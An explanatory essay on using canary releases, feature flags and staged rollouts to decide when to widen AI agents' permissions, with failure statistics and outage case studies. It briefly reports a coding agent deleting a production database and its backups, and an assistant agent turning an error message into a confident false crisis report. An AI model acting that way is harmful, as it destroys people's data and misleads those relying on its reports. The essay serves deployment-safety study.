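# Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollouts as evidence for widening what AI agents may do

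## How gradual releases work and what it means to widen an agent's scope

Software companies usually release a new version of a program to a small share of users first, watch for trouble, and extend it to more users in steps if none appears. They now also release AI agents this way. These are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions of their own, such as sending messages or buying things. Companies can extend what an agent may do as well as how many people use it, and a first stage without trouble can tempt them to extend both.

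### Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollouts

A canary release gives a new version to a small group of users while everybody else keeps the old one. *Canary Release* (2014), an entry on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, traces the name to the caged canaries that miners carried underground, because toxic gas would kill the bird before it killed them. If the new version causes problems, engineers route its users back to the old one, which is called a rollback. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. Under this definition, giving a new version to 5% of users without measuring anything is not a canary release. The evaluation compares the canary with a baseline group, the users or traffic still on the old version.

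A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without installing new code. *Flipping Out*, a post by developers at the photo-sharing site Flickr, gave an early description. The developers kept half-built features on the live servers behind a condition in the code and launched each one by changing a single "false" to "true".

A staged rollout expands a release in planned steps, each with a condition for moving to the next. According to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, developers using Google's Android app store set the percentage of users who receive an update and raise it over time, and the store picks those users at random for each new release.

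*Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) follows an invented change from development to full release. A team rewrites a central algorithm in a town-planning game but keeps the old code, and a flag controls which version runs. The team runs automated tests with the flag on and with it off. It then turns the flag on in the live game for its own staff, who are identified by a special cookie. Next, the team starts a canary release, using a calculation on user IDs to choose a random 1% of players. These players get the new algorithm on every visit, while the other 99% keep the old one. The team compares engagement and revenue in the two groups, finds no ill effect, and changes the configuration to give everyone the new algorithm.

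Hodgson's team jumps from 1% to everyone. Real companies usually put more steps between, and their patience varies a good deal. A worked example on the Android Developers Blog (2018) goes from employees to 10% of users on a Wednesday and to all of them on the Thursday, if crash reports and feedback look good. At LinkedIn, as Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report, the average experiment took four steps of about six days each. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, recommend the following sequence from their work at Microsoft, where engineers call the steps rings:

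| Ring | Users | Time in the ring | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | People use the feature; no bug worsens crash rates and similar measures by more than about 10% |
| Internal (other staff) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | The same limit on bugs; no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | Measures of the feature itself improve; nothing else gets worse |
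| Production (everyone) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | A measured benefit, perhaps after weighing gains against losses |

### What fixes an agent's scope

An OpenAI Forum event page describes agentic AI as systems that perform complex tasks with minimal supervision. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are a current example. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each Dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, and the user gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own.

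An agent's scope is what it may do, as set by its tools, permissions, data, environments and freedom to act without approval. Exposure is the number of users a system serves, tasks it performs or miles it drives at a given stage. A company can increase either one without changing the other.

An agent's scope is determined by its settings, including which tools it has and whether it can write with them or only read. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, notes that a Dot uses read-only tools when it looks through its user's apps in the background for ways to help. Network access can be a separate setting. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), a guide to user roles in ChatGPT for universities, lists one permission for using the coding agent Codex and another for letting Codex reach the internet. Scope also depends on limits, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of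 Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting the number of tool calls, the kinds of data, the running time and the total budget. Time without supervision can be limited too, so an agent that must report back after ten minutes has a narrower scope than one that runs all night with the same tools.

Approval rules may matter most. The agents that OpenAI sells to companies for shared work need a person's approval by default before they write or change anything, but whoever builds the agent can configure this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. For Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, *Use Grok Bot* explains that tapping "Always allow" on one request saves a standing rule that lets similar actions run without asking. A user can therefore widen the agent's scope with a single tap in the middle of a task, outside any rollout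 plan.

Operators choose all of these settings, which are separate from the model itself. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what a system is able to do on one scale and what its operators let it do on another. Its example is an agent that finds and repairs gaps in a company's data. The same agent can make the repairs while a supervisor approves the consequential ones, or it can only recommend repairs for people to make.

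### Three changes that one rollout can mix

A rollout of an agent can therefore contain a new model version, more users, a wider scope, or any mixture of these. Dots have had most of these mixtures. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that they launched on GPT-6 Astra, an existing model, so OpenAI widened the scope a great deal without changing the model. On 2 December it extended Dots from Pro subscribers to those on the cheaper Plus plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the same update let Dots sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States also got Wallet, which completes purchases with the user's approval. The head of the project credited the expansion to gains in the capability and efficiency of OpenAI's models, so the model may have changed as well.

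If Dots start causing trouble in mid-December, the cause could be the new users, the new abilities or the model, and a total count of incidents won't show which. A lack of incidents is just as hard to interpret, because few or no incidents among Pro subscribers in the autumn would only show how Dots worked for those people, mostly or entirely without the new way of signing in.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logging the versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy for every run, which at least lets engineers sort incidents afterwards. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run online services, argues that promotion should depend on the authority an agent has actually exercised, whatever the model is capable of, and that operators should revoke the promotion when the evidence, the interface or the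 operating conditions change materially. By that rule, a spotless record of reading calendars would justify letting an agent read more calendars, but not letting it make purchases.

### From "draft" to "send"

An agent that reads a user's inbox and writes replies might, in its first release, save each reply as a draft for the user to read and send. In the next release, it might send the replies itself. The code change may be a single flag switched from false to true, with the same model, prompt and users.

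A bad draft irritates the user for a few seconds, unless the user misses the mistake. A bad message that has been sent may have given a salary list to the wrong colleague or accepted a supplier's price, and turning the flag back to false does not retrieve it. More generally, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes that restoring an old configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside the system. Some problems cannot occur in draft mode at all, such as two automatic systems answering each other all night, because both must be able to send.

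Agent developers know that this step is different. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes permission levels that run from asking every time to allowing everything, and lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Futurism reported at the time that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, was supposed to ask before sending any email. Reynar quotes a story from the Dots launch in which an early tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved; without that approval, the same skill would send invoices that nobody had looked at.

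In a hypothetical drafting stage, an agent writes 50,000 drafts for a thousand users over two weeks. In 100 of them it copies in somebody who should not see the message, and the users notice and delete the name every time. The company counts no incidents, but there would have been 100 leaks if the agent had been sending the messages itself. If the company logged the users' corrections, it knows roughly what to expect from the next release. If it logged only errors and complaints, it has learned almost nothing about sending, because those records show no problems.

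The size of an edit is thus a poor guide to how much care it needs. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* puts a change of wording in its lowest risk tier and a change to external-action permissions in its highest. It says an ordinary canary on part of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but suggests keeping the approvals or using shadow mode for one that changes records or triggers external processes. In shadow mode, the agent works on real inputs, but its proposed actions are only logged.

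### Limiting damage and producing evidence

One purpose of a small first stage is to limit the damage from a bad change, which engineers call its "blast radius". Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment practices* gives a smaller blast radius as a benefit of deploying gradually. In Google's example, a version that fails 20% of requests and runs on 5% of the traffic raises the overall failure rate by only one percentage point. A footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks from this calculation. That exclusion matters a lot for agents, because if one user's agent emails the customer database to a stranger, the leak is just as serious when 95% of users don't have the agent yet.

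The other job is to produce evidence for the decision to expand, which a small release does poorly. Xu and colleagues tell LinkedIn's engineers to use the early steps to contain risk, and to decide whether a feature is good only at an even split between old and new, where the comparison is most precise. In their example, a feature lowers revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks at 10% of users would lose more money than running it for two days at 50%, and only the 50% run would reveal the loss. In the Microsoft rings, Xia and colleagues expect the first ring to reveal changes of about 10% in a measure such as crashes, the much larger group of outside volunteers to reveal changes of about 3%, and full production to reveal changes of 0.5% or less.

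Who takes part in a gradual release matters as well as how many. Suppose a company lets 100 employees use the sending version of the email agent for one working week, with a limit of ten messages a day each. At most 5,000 messages go out, all of them to colleagues. This limits damage very well, but it provides almost no evidence about how the agent writes to customers.

A company may also start small for reasons that have little to do with either job. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots began with Pro subscribers only because the feature needs a lot of computing power and a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. OpenAI later said that efficiency gains had made the December expansion possible. It may well have tested the agents' behaviour too, but a larger audience alone doesn't show that an agent passed such a test.

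### Rare, delayed and silent failures

Some failures are so rare that a whole rollout stage can pass without one. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, recounts a company founder's statement that a coding agent deleted the firm's production database and all its backups in a single call to a cloud provider. A failure like that is obvious once it happens, but a very large number of uneventful sessions may come first.

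In a delayed failure, the harm becomes visible only some time after the action that caused it. For example, the email agent agrees in March to a supplier's new renewal terms, and the larger bill arrives the following January. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as the system takes to complete one unit of work, such as encoding one video. If the renewal is complete only when its consequences appear, it takes ten months, and few companies would extend a rollout stage that long.

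A silent failure triggers no alarm, error or complaint when it happens. For example, the data-repair agent in *Separating Capability from Permission* can start a backfill, a job that fills in missing past records. An ungoverned backfill can lower the quality of the data without anyone noticing. The job finishes normally, but the reports that use the data are wrong. A company's detection rate is the share of failures that its monitoring recognises as failures. Monitoring that looks for crashes and error codes has a detection rate of about zero for polite, well-formed emails sent to the wrong person. A single failure can be rare, delayed and silent at once.

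*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes four tiers of trust for agents that help deploy code to live services, with promotion based on past performance. An agent that only makes recommendations may start acting with approval after 30 decisions at 85% accuracy. After 50 actions that match human approval 90% of the time, it may act alone within narrow bounds. After 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations, confirmed by expert review and automated tests, it may act with full autonomy, subject to continuous audit and a kill switch. But an agent with a 1% chance of violating policy in each deployment has a better than one-in-three chance of completing those 100 without a violation. Companies that release chatbots, browser agents, coding agents and robotaxis in stages face the same problem of judging how much they have learned, from an early stage with no visible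 failures, about the failures to expect at a wider scope.

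## What canary releases catch and miss in ordinary software

Engineers have had years to learn how to judge early releases of ordinary software, and some companies have published detailed accounts of bad changes that got through anyway. Ordinary software is easier to judge than an agent because the same input mostly produces the same output and crashes are easy to count. If canary releases miss a kind of fault in ordinary software, they will probably miss it in agents too.

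### How engineers judge a canary

Engineers first choose which traffic to send to the new version, and this traffic should resemble the rest. Google advises using more canary traffic for a service with varied requests than for one whose requests are similar. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at three in the morning would probably miss them. Google also recommends running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's measurements.

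Next, engineers need a baseline group. It is safer to run the old and new versions at the same time, because comparing the service before and after a Monday release would compare a weekend with a working day. Kayenta, an open-source tool from Google and Netflix, automates this comparison. As Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* explains, engineers send a small share of traffic, such as 1%, to the canary and set up a fresh copy of the old version as the baseline, leaving the main service alone. Both copies are equally new, so neither benefits from caches filled over weeks of running.

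The canary and baseline groups usually share databases and networks, so a bad canary can slow down the baseline too. The comparison may then show no difference even though service is getting worse for everyone. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed targets. Agents could blur the comparison further, because an agent in the canary group can send messages to people in the baseline group.

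The choice of metrics comes third. Google suggests ranking them by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. Error rates and response times usually qualify. Processor use often doesn't, because it can rise without harming anyone. Engineers need to measure each metric separately for each version. In Google's example of a faulty canary, the whole service's error rate rises by one point, which could be mistaken for noise, but the canary's own error rate makes the fault obvious.

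Xia and colleagues recommend checking the measurements before reading any result. If a rollout should put half the users in each group and the recorded split is clearly different, Microsoft's engineers typically discard the comparison. Otherwise, a version that crashes before it can report anything would look healthier than it is. On a new product, the engineers first run a trial in which both groups get the same version, to see how much the numbers differ when nothing has changed.

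How long a stage should run depends mostly on how many users it can supply. In Office's first ring, Xia and colleagues needed seven days to detect a 10% change in a typical crash metric. Because mostly the same people keep coming back, another seven days would have added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change to about 8%, so they recommend moving on after a week.

Finally, engineers need a rule for stopping or expanding. Kayenta, which runs in the release system Spinnaker, has a standard judge that applies a Mann-Whitney test to each metric. The test ranks the measurements from both groups together and checks whether those from one group tend to be higher. The judge then labels the metric "High", "Low", "Pass" or "Nodata", according to *How canary judgment works* in Spinnaker's guide. The judge combines the results into a score, and Spinnaker's *Best practices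 for configuring canary* suggests starting with thresholds of 95 for a pass and 75 for a marginal result.

"Pass" means that the test found no significant difference, which often happens when there are too few measurements. "Nodata" means there was too little data to compare. Engineers can mark a metric as one that must have data, so that missing data counts against the canary, but they can only do this for metrics they have thought of.

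### How much data a small difference takes

Suppose the old version of an agent fails on 1% of tasks and the new version on 1.2%. The company wants a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Xia and colleagues' rule of thumb for the size of each group is 16 times the variance, divided by the square of the difference. A task that fails with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p), which is about 0.0109 at the midpoint of 1.1%. The squared difference is 0.002², or 0.000004, so the rule gives about 43,500 tasks per group. A fuller calculation gives 42,700.

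The company therefore needs about 43,000 independent tasks in each group. The old version would fail about 430 of them and the new version about 516, and everything depends on telling those 86 extra failures from luck. Even then, the company would overlook the rise one time in five. The same calculation for other failure rates shows how quickly the requirement grows as the difference shrinks:

| Failure rate of the new version (old version: 1%) | Tasks needed in each group |
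|---|---|
| 20% | About 40 |
| 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1.2% | About 43,000 |
| 1.1% | About 163,000 |

If the canary receives 1% of tasks, the service must handle 4.3 million tasks for the canary to reach 43,000. Using all the remaining traffic as the baseline roughly halves the number of canary tasks needed, because the old version's failure rate is then known almost exactly.

These figures also assume that task results are independent, which is doubtful for agents. A user who asks for the same kind of report every morning will tend to get the same kind of mistake. If each user contributes 20 tasks, and one user's results have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 124,000 in each group. If a stage produces no failures, there is no rise to test for, and the company needs to estimate an upper limit on the failure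 rate instead.

### Why repeated checking raises false alarms

Engineers don't want to wait for 43,000 tasks when the new version is plainly broken, so they run the test early and repeatedly. An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if they run it once. Each further check is another chance for a large difference to appear at random, and engineers who stop at the first alarm never see that difference fade. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix did this with Kayenta.

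They measured the effect in 100 simulations. Each simulation drew random numbers for two groups from the same distribution, so any alarm was false. They tested after every new pair of numbers, up to 5,000 in each group. A single test on each simulation would have given about five false alarms. With continuous checking, the Mann-Whitney test gave 57 false alarms and another common test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, gave 64. Their own sequential test, built for continuous checking, gave none.

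The sequential test compares two curves, one for each group, that show what share of the measurements falls at or below each value. Engineers draw a band around each observed curve that should contain the true curve. For n measurements and a chance of error α, the ordinary band extends √(ln(2/α) / 2n) on either side and is valid for a single check. Lindon and colleagues use a wider band, from earlier work by Howard and Ramdas, which extends 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n) and is valid for all n simultaneously, so engineers can check after each measurement and stop as soon as the two groups' bands don't overlap at some value.

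The sequential band is less sensitive at any one moment. With 5,000 measurements and a 5% chance of error, it extends 3.9 percentage points either side of the curve, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary band. The trade-off is worthwhile for a company that intends to keep checking the results anyway.

Comparing whole curves also reveals changes that an average can hide. Netflix, for example, measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. A new version could leave the average delay unchanged but make a few viewers wait far longer, which Netflix's engineers regard as a severe fault.

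Lindon and colleagues describe two real canaries. In the first, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that the median delay had grown, by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug stopped playback on some devices, and the test detected within about 11 seconds that films were starting less often. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. The second canary is more instructive for agents because the engineers counted successful starts, and that count drops whenever a film fails to start, even though the failure might produce no error message.

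Detection this fast needs a lot of traffic. Netflix kept the volumes confidential, so readers can't convert the seconds into numbers of viewers. Lindon and colleagues do say that events from rarely used devices take longer to test. Viewing habits also change with the time of day, which breaks one of the method's assumptions over a long test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) found, using data from a streaming canary, that statistically adjusting for known differences between devices can shorten such tests.

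The method also lets engineers set a tolerance and stop the test once it can exclude any larger difference between the versions. Unlike an ordinary "Pass", this result puts a limit on how much worse the new version can be. By the paper's formula for a single look at the data, excluding a difference of more than one percentage point anywhere on the curve, with 95% confidence, takes about 350,000 measurements in each group.

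### What these comparisons catch

Xia and colleagues examined several months of controlled rollouts of Microsoft Office in 2018. In the two employee-only rings, 35% of rollouts significantly moved a guardrail metric, a measure such as crashes or loading time that a release must not make worse. Of these, 79% did so within three days and the rest within seven. Some of these movements were probably due to chance, because at the threshold the researchers used, a rollout with 20 independent metrics would have an 18% chance of at least one false movement. About 30% of rollouts in the later, larger rings also moved a guardrail metric, mostly by less than 10%. The small early rings could hardly have detected changes of that size.

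A comparison can also reveal problems that aren't apparent from users' comments. When the Microsoft Word team tried a new default view on Android devices, most of the users who sent comments said they really liked it. One overall measure of success was about 2.5% higher with the new view. But engagement rose only among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited documents, and it fell among those who only read them. Users also switched away from the default view within five seconds 13% more often. The team redesigned the feature.

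Engineers at the navigation company Waze estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents, including most of those that users would notice, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. The other three quarters are left to other defences. Microsoft has built a system called Gandalf for faults that appear later or somewhere else. It matches signs of trouble across the Azure cloud against every rollout in progress, over both short and long periods, as described in *An Intelligent, End-To-End Analytics Service for Safe Deployment in Large-Scale Cloud Infrastructure*.

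### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added extra quota checks to the program and released the new code region by region. Nothing went wrong in any region because the faulty code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and there were no such policies at the time.

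Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a quota policy change arrived with some fields unintentionally blank, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, the blank fields caused Service Control to run the new code for the first time. The code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" to switch it off, which they finished applying everywhere within 40 minutes. In some larger regions, all the copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they depended on. One of these regions, us-central1, took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. A first, shorter report from Google Workspace (2025) lists the whole outage as lasting three hours and affecting dozens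 of products, including Gmail and cloud storage. Google's status page was also down, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers lost their own monitoring at the same time because it ran on Google Cloud.

The faults that canaries caught at Netflix and Microsoft were frequent, appeared within seconds or days, changed a number that engineers were already watching, and lay in code that the canary traffic used. Once triggered, Google's fault was also frequent, quick to appear and visible in numbers that engineers were watching. But the canary traffic did not use the faulty code, so the rollout of 29 May could have continued for months in every region without revealing the fault. Xia and colleagues' first condition for leaving the first ring is that people are using the new feature. A counter for the new quota checks would have read zero, so the release would not have advanced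 under that rule.

Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions this, since the fault stayed hidden in the live service for two weeks. The objection is a good one, because if engineers had turned the flag on in every region before anybody wrote a policy that triggered the fault, such a policy would still have caused the same worldwide crash. A flag would have helped if it had still been on in only one region on 12 June, or if turning it on had prompted somebody to test the new checks with a real policy.

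Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that one team's process failed. The engineers may have believed that the gradual release protected them, not knowing that the code never ran, or they may have relied too much on the red button. In the first case, the clean rollout itself did some harm by giving them false confidence.

### Updates that went everywhere at once

In July 2024 a content update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It did not stage its frequent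 content updates, which direct the software to look for particular signs of attack.

In February, a new version of CrowdStrike's program introduced a type of content with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, in the tests and the first updates of this type. The program therefore never tried to read the missing value. The company released four such updates in March and April without trouble. On 19 July it released two more, and one of them required an actual match in the 21st field. Computers that received that update crashed the next time Windows passed the program an event of the relevant kind.

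CrowdStrike says it released the 19 July updates partly because four earlier ones had succeeded. Those releases had shown that content with a wildcard was safe, but the company treated them as evidence about content without one. A company makes the same kind of inference when it grants an agent a new permission because of its good record with the old ones.

A canary would very probably have caught this fault, since it appeared quickly and crashed the computer. The engineers would have had to notice that machines had stopped reporting, because a crashed computer can't send an error message. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% as many Windows computers were online with Falcon as before the update.

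Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation of the first from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. A change to a database's permissions made it write duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size and went out to every machine on the network, where it exceeded a limit in the software and caused the software to crash. Because the change was to the database and the crash was in other programs, a canary release of those programs would have had nothing new to test.

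A feature flag is also a piece of configuration, and changing one can itself cause an outage. In May 2025, a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag in the Google Cloud service that rents out virtual machines (Google Cloud, 2025). This slowed or blocked the creation of new machines in two regions for 8 hours and 42 minutes. The flag had presumably worked while it was on, but that didn't make it safe to turn off.

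### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made its program check that a value exists before reading it. It also began testing every field with non-wildcard values. Content updates now start with a canary and pass through successive rings with a waiting period in each, and customers can decide when and where to install them. Staging alone could miss the mismatch, because a canary of content with a wildcard in the 21st field would have passed, as the March and April releases did.

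Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default. It also promised to review all systems that copy data around the world, so that new data spreads in steps with time to detect problems. The second measure is more relevant to the June crash because it would probably have confined the crash to the first places that received the blank fields. Microsoft Azure also says it aims to release configuration changes in its cloud through the same stages as code.

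Google also wants Service Control to "fail open", which means that requests still go through when a check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, where at worst some customers use more than their share for a while. Failing open would be dangerous for a check that requires an agent to get approval before sending money, so the agent should stop if that check crashes.

Gradual release delays urgent changes to content and configuration. CrowdStrike's updates exist to respond quickly to new attacks, and while an update is held in one ring, the other customers lack the protection. The conflict is milder for an agent's permissions, because granting a permission is seldom as urgent as withdrawing one. A company that discovers its agent leaking data wants to withdraw a permission everywhere at once, but it can usually grant new ones gradually.

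Granting an agent a permission can activate behavior that the canary never exercised, as the policy change did at Google. Suppose a company gives all its customers a version of the email agent that can accept suppliers' contracts, but only once a customer's administrator allows it. The canary runs for a month, and its error rates and response times match the baseline, but the agent accepts no contracts in that time. If the company then recommends the setting to every administrator on the same day, the agent will accept its first contracts at thousands of businesses at once.

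## How much a small rollout can reveal about rare, delayed and silent failures

A canary may also show no failures because it was too small to include a rare one. The chance of this is easy to calculate under a few assumptions, but several of them are doubtful for agents.

The calculations below assume a hypothetical company whose agent handles email and purchasing for 100,000 businesses. Each business gives the agent ten tasks a day, so it handles a million tasks daily. The company gives a new version to a random 1% of these customers for seven days, so the canary covers 1,000 customers and 70,000 tasks. Unknown to the company, the new version causes one serious failure per 100,000 tasks.

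### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a stage has n tasks, each with probability p of failing. If the tasks are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of another, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example, p is 0.00001 and n is 70,000. The canary has 0.7 failures on average and about a 50% chance of at least one. At full service, the same agent would cause about ten serious failures a day.

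Running the canary for 30 days would bring it to 300,000 tasks and raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to 95%. Full service would handle that many tasks in about seven hours. Either way, the agent would cause three failures on average, because a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure always requires enough tasks to produce about three. Extra traffic therefore lets the company reach that chance sooner but does not reduce the expected harm.

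### The rule of three

In practice the company doesn't know p, but it can use a clean record to put an upper bound on it. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would still produce a clean stage 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, applies when n independent tasks produce no failures. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

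A clean canary of 70,000 tasks therefore gives an upper bound of one failure in about 23,000 tasks, or 43 a day at full service. If the true rate were above that bound, fewer than one such canary in 20 would be clean. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent is below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations could still have a complication rate of 3%. The rule can't be applied without the number of cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a published 0% with no denominator doesn't establish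 that there were zero events, because the developer may have rounded the figure.

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists the textbook conditions as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. A canary release of an agent can violate all three, because the same customers come back every day, failures can range from a clumsy sentence to a leaked database, and the failure rate shifts with the mix of tasks.

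The rule also covers only failures that the company has defined. Most canaries reveal some failures, which engineers fix, and the company then wants to know how many other kinds remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares this to estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. The classic Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 14 kinds of failure had each appeared once in the canary's 70,000 tasks, about one task in 5,000 would fail in a way not seen before, or about 200 tasks a day when full service begins.

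Li and colleagues tested their method on 5,001 real coding sessions. An AI judge helped them sort the failures into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%.

### Harm that surfaces later

Suppose that harm from a failure takes 30 days on average to become visible, with exponentially distributed delays. Harm that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing each day, so some appears within hours and some after months. In a week-long canary, a failure in the first hour has nearly the full week to become visible, while one on the last afternoon has almost no time. For a stage of T days and an average delay of τ days, the share of failures visible by the end is 1 − (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ)).

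When T is 7 and τ is 30, the share is 10.8%. The average number of visible failures falls from 0.7 to 0.076, and the chance that any failure is visible by day seven is about 7%.

A company that divides its visible failures by all 70,000 tasks treats tasks from an hour ago as fully checked. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* finds the same weakness in the usual estimate of drug risks, which divides the number of patients with an observed event by the number of all patients, including those whose follow-up ended early. The canary's tasks provide only as much evidence as about 7,600 fully observed ones. By the rule of three, a week with no visible failures is then consistent with up to about 400 failures a day at full service.

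Waiting recovers most of the lost information. If the company stops the canary after a week but keeps watching, its chance of seeing a failure rises to about 38% after another 30 days and 49% after 90. It can't rise above 50%, because half of all such canaries contain no failure.

The exponential assumption favors the canary because it lets some harm surface early. If a contract renews at a higher price after ten months, the increase won't appear until then, however many such contracts the agent accepts. Problems introduced by coding agents can also last a long time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI-written changes had introduced into software projects, and 22.7% were still in the code, some after more than nine months. Many of those may never hurt anyone, but a week of monitoring wouldn't show which ones will.

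Drug regulators set targets for how long patients take a drug as well as how many take it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for drugs taken long term, calls for about 1,500 patients in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for at least a year. Under the guideline, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the yearly rate is taken to be probably no higher than 3%, which follows from the rule of three. The guideline is based on evidence that most side effects first occur within a few months, and it calls for more or longer data when there is reason to expect late harm. Agent developers have much less experience of when the harm from an agent's mistakes appears.

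### Failures that monitoring does not recognise

If the monitoring detects only one visible failure in five, the company's chance of noticing anything during the week falls to about 1.5%. About 98.5% of this agent's canaries would therefore look clean, compared with all of a flawless agent's, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart.

| What the company can see during the week | Chance of noticing a failure | Failures a day at full service that a clean week leaves possible (true number: 10) |
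|---|---|---|
| Every failure, immediately | 50% | Up to 43 |
| Failures whose harm has surfaced (average delay 30 days) | 7% | Up to about 400 |
| One in five of those | 1.5% | Up to about 2,000 |

The one-in-five rate is an assumption, and few companies know their own rate. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes how systems that run language models can fail, for example by dropping part of a conversation or substituting a cheaper model, while still returning a normal success code and passing every health check. It argues that incident records under-represent such failures because most companies have no way to notice them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of agents at work and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one in six, in which passing tests hid a security problem. The tasks came from security-focused collections, so the share in ordinary work could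 be quite different.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal-assistant agent that had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. In eight weeks it had 22 silent incidents, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, backups to an external disk kept failing because the operating system denied access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, and their empty output looked normal. In another, an error message got into the agent's source material, and the agent turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The study covers one small system and leaves out any failure that nobody has discovered yet.

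Drug-safety analysts sometimes allow for missing reports by multiplying the number of reported cases by up to ten, according to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*. This doesn't work when no failures have been recorded, because ten times zero is zero. The company has to reduce its number of tasks instead, counting 70,000 as 14,000 if it detects a fifth of failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no reported harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

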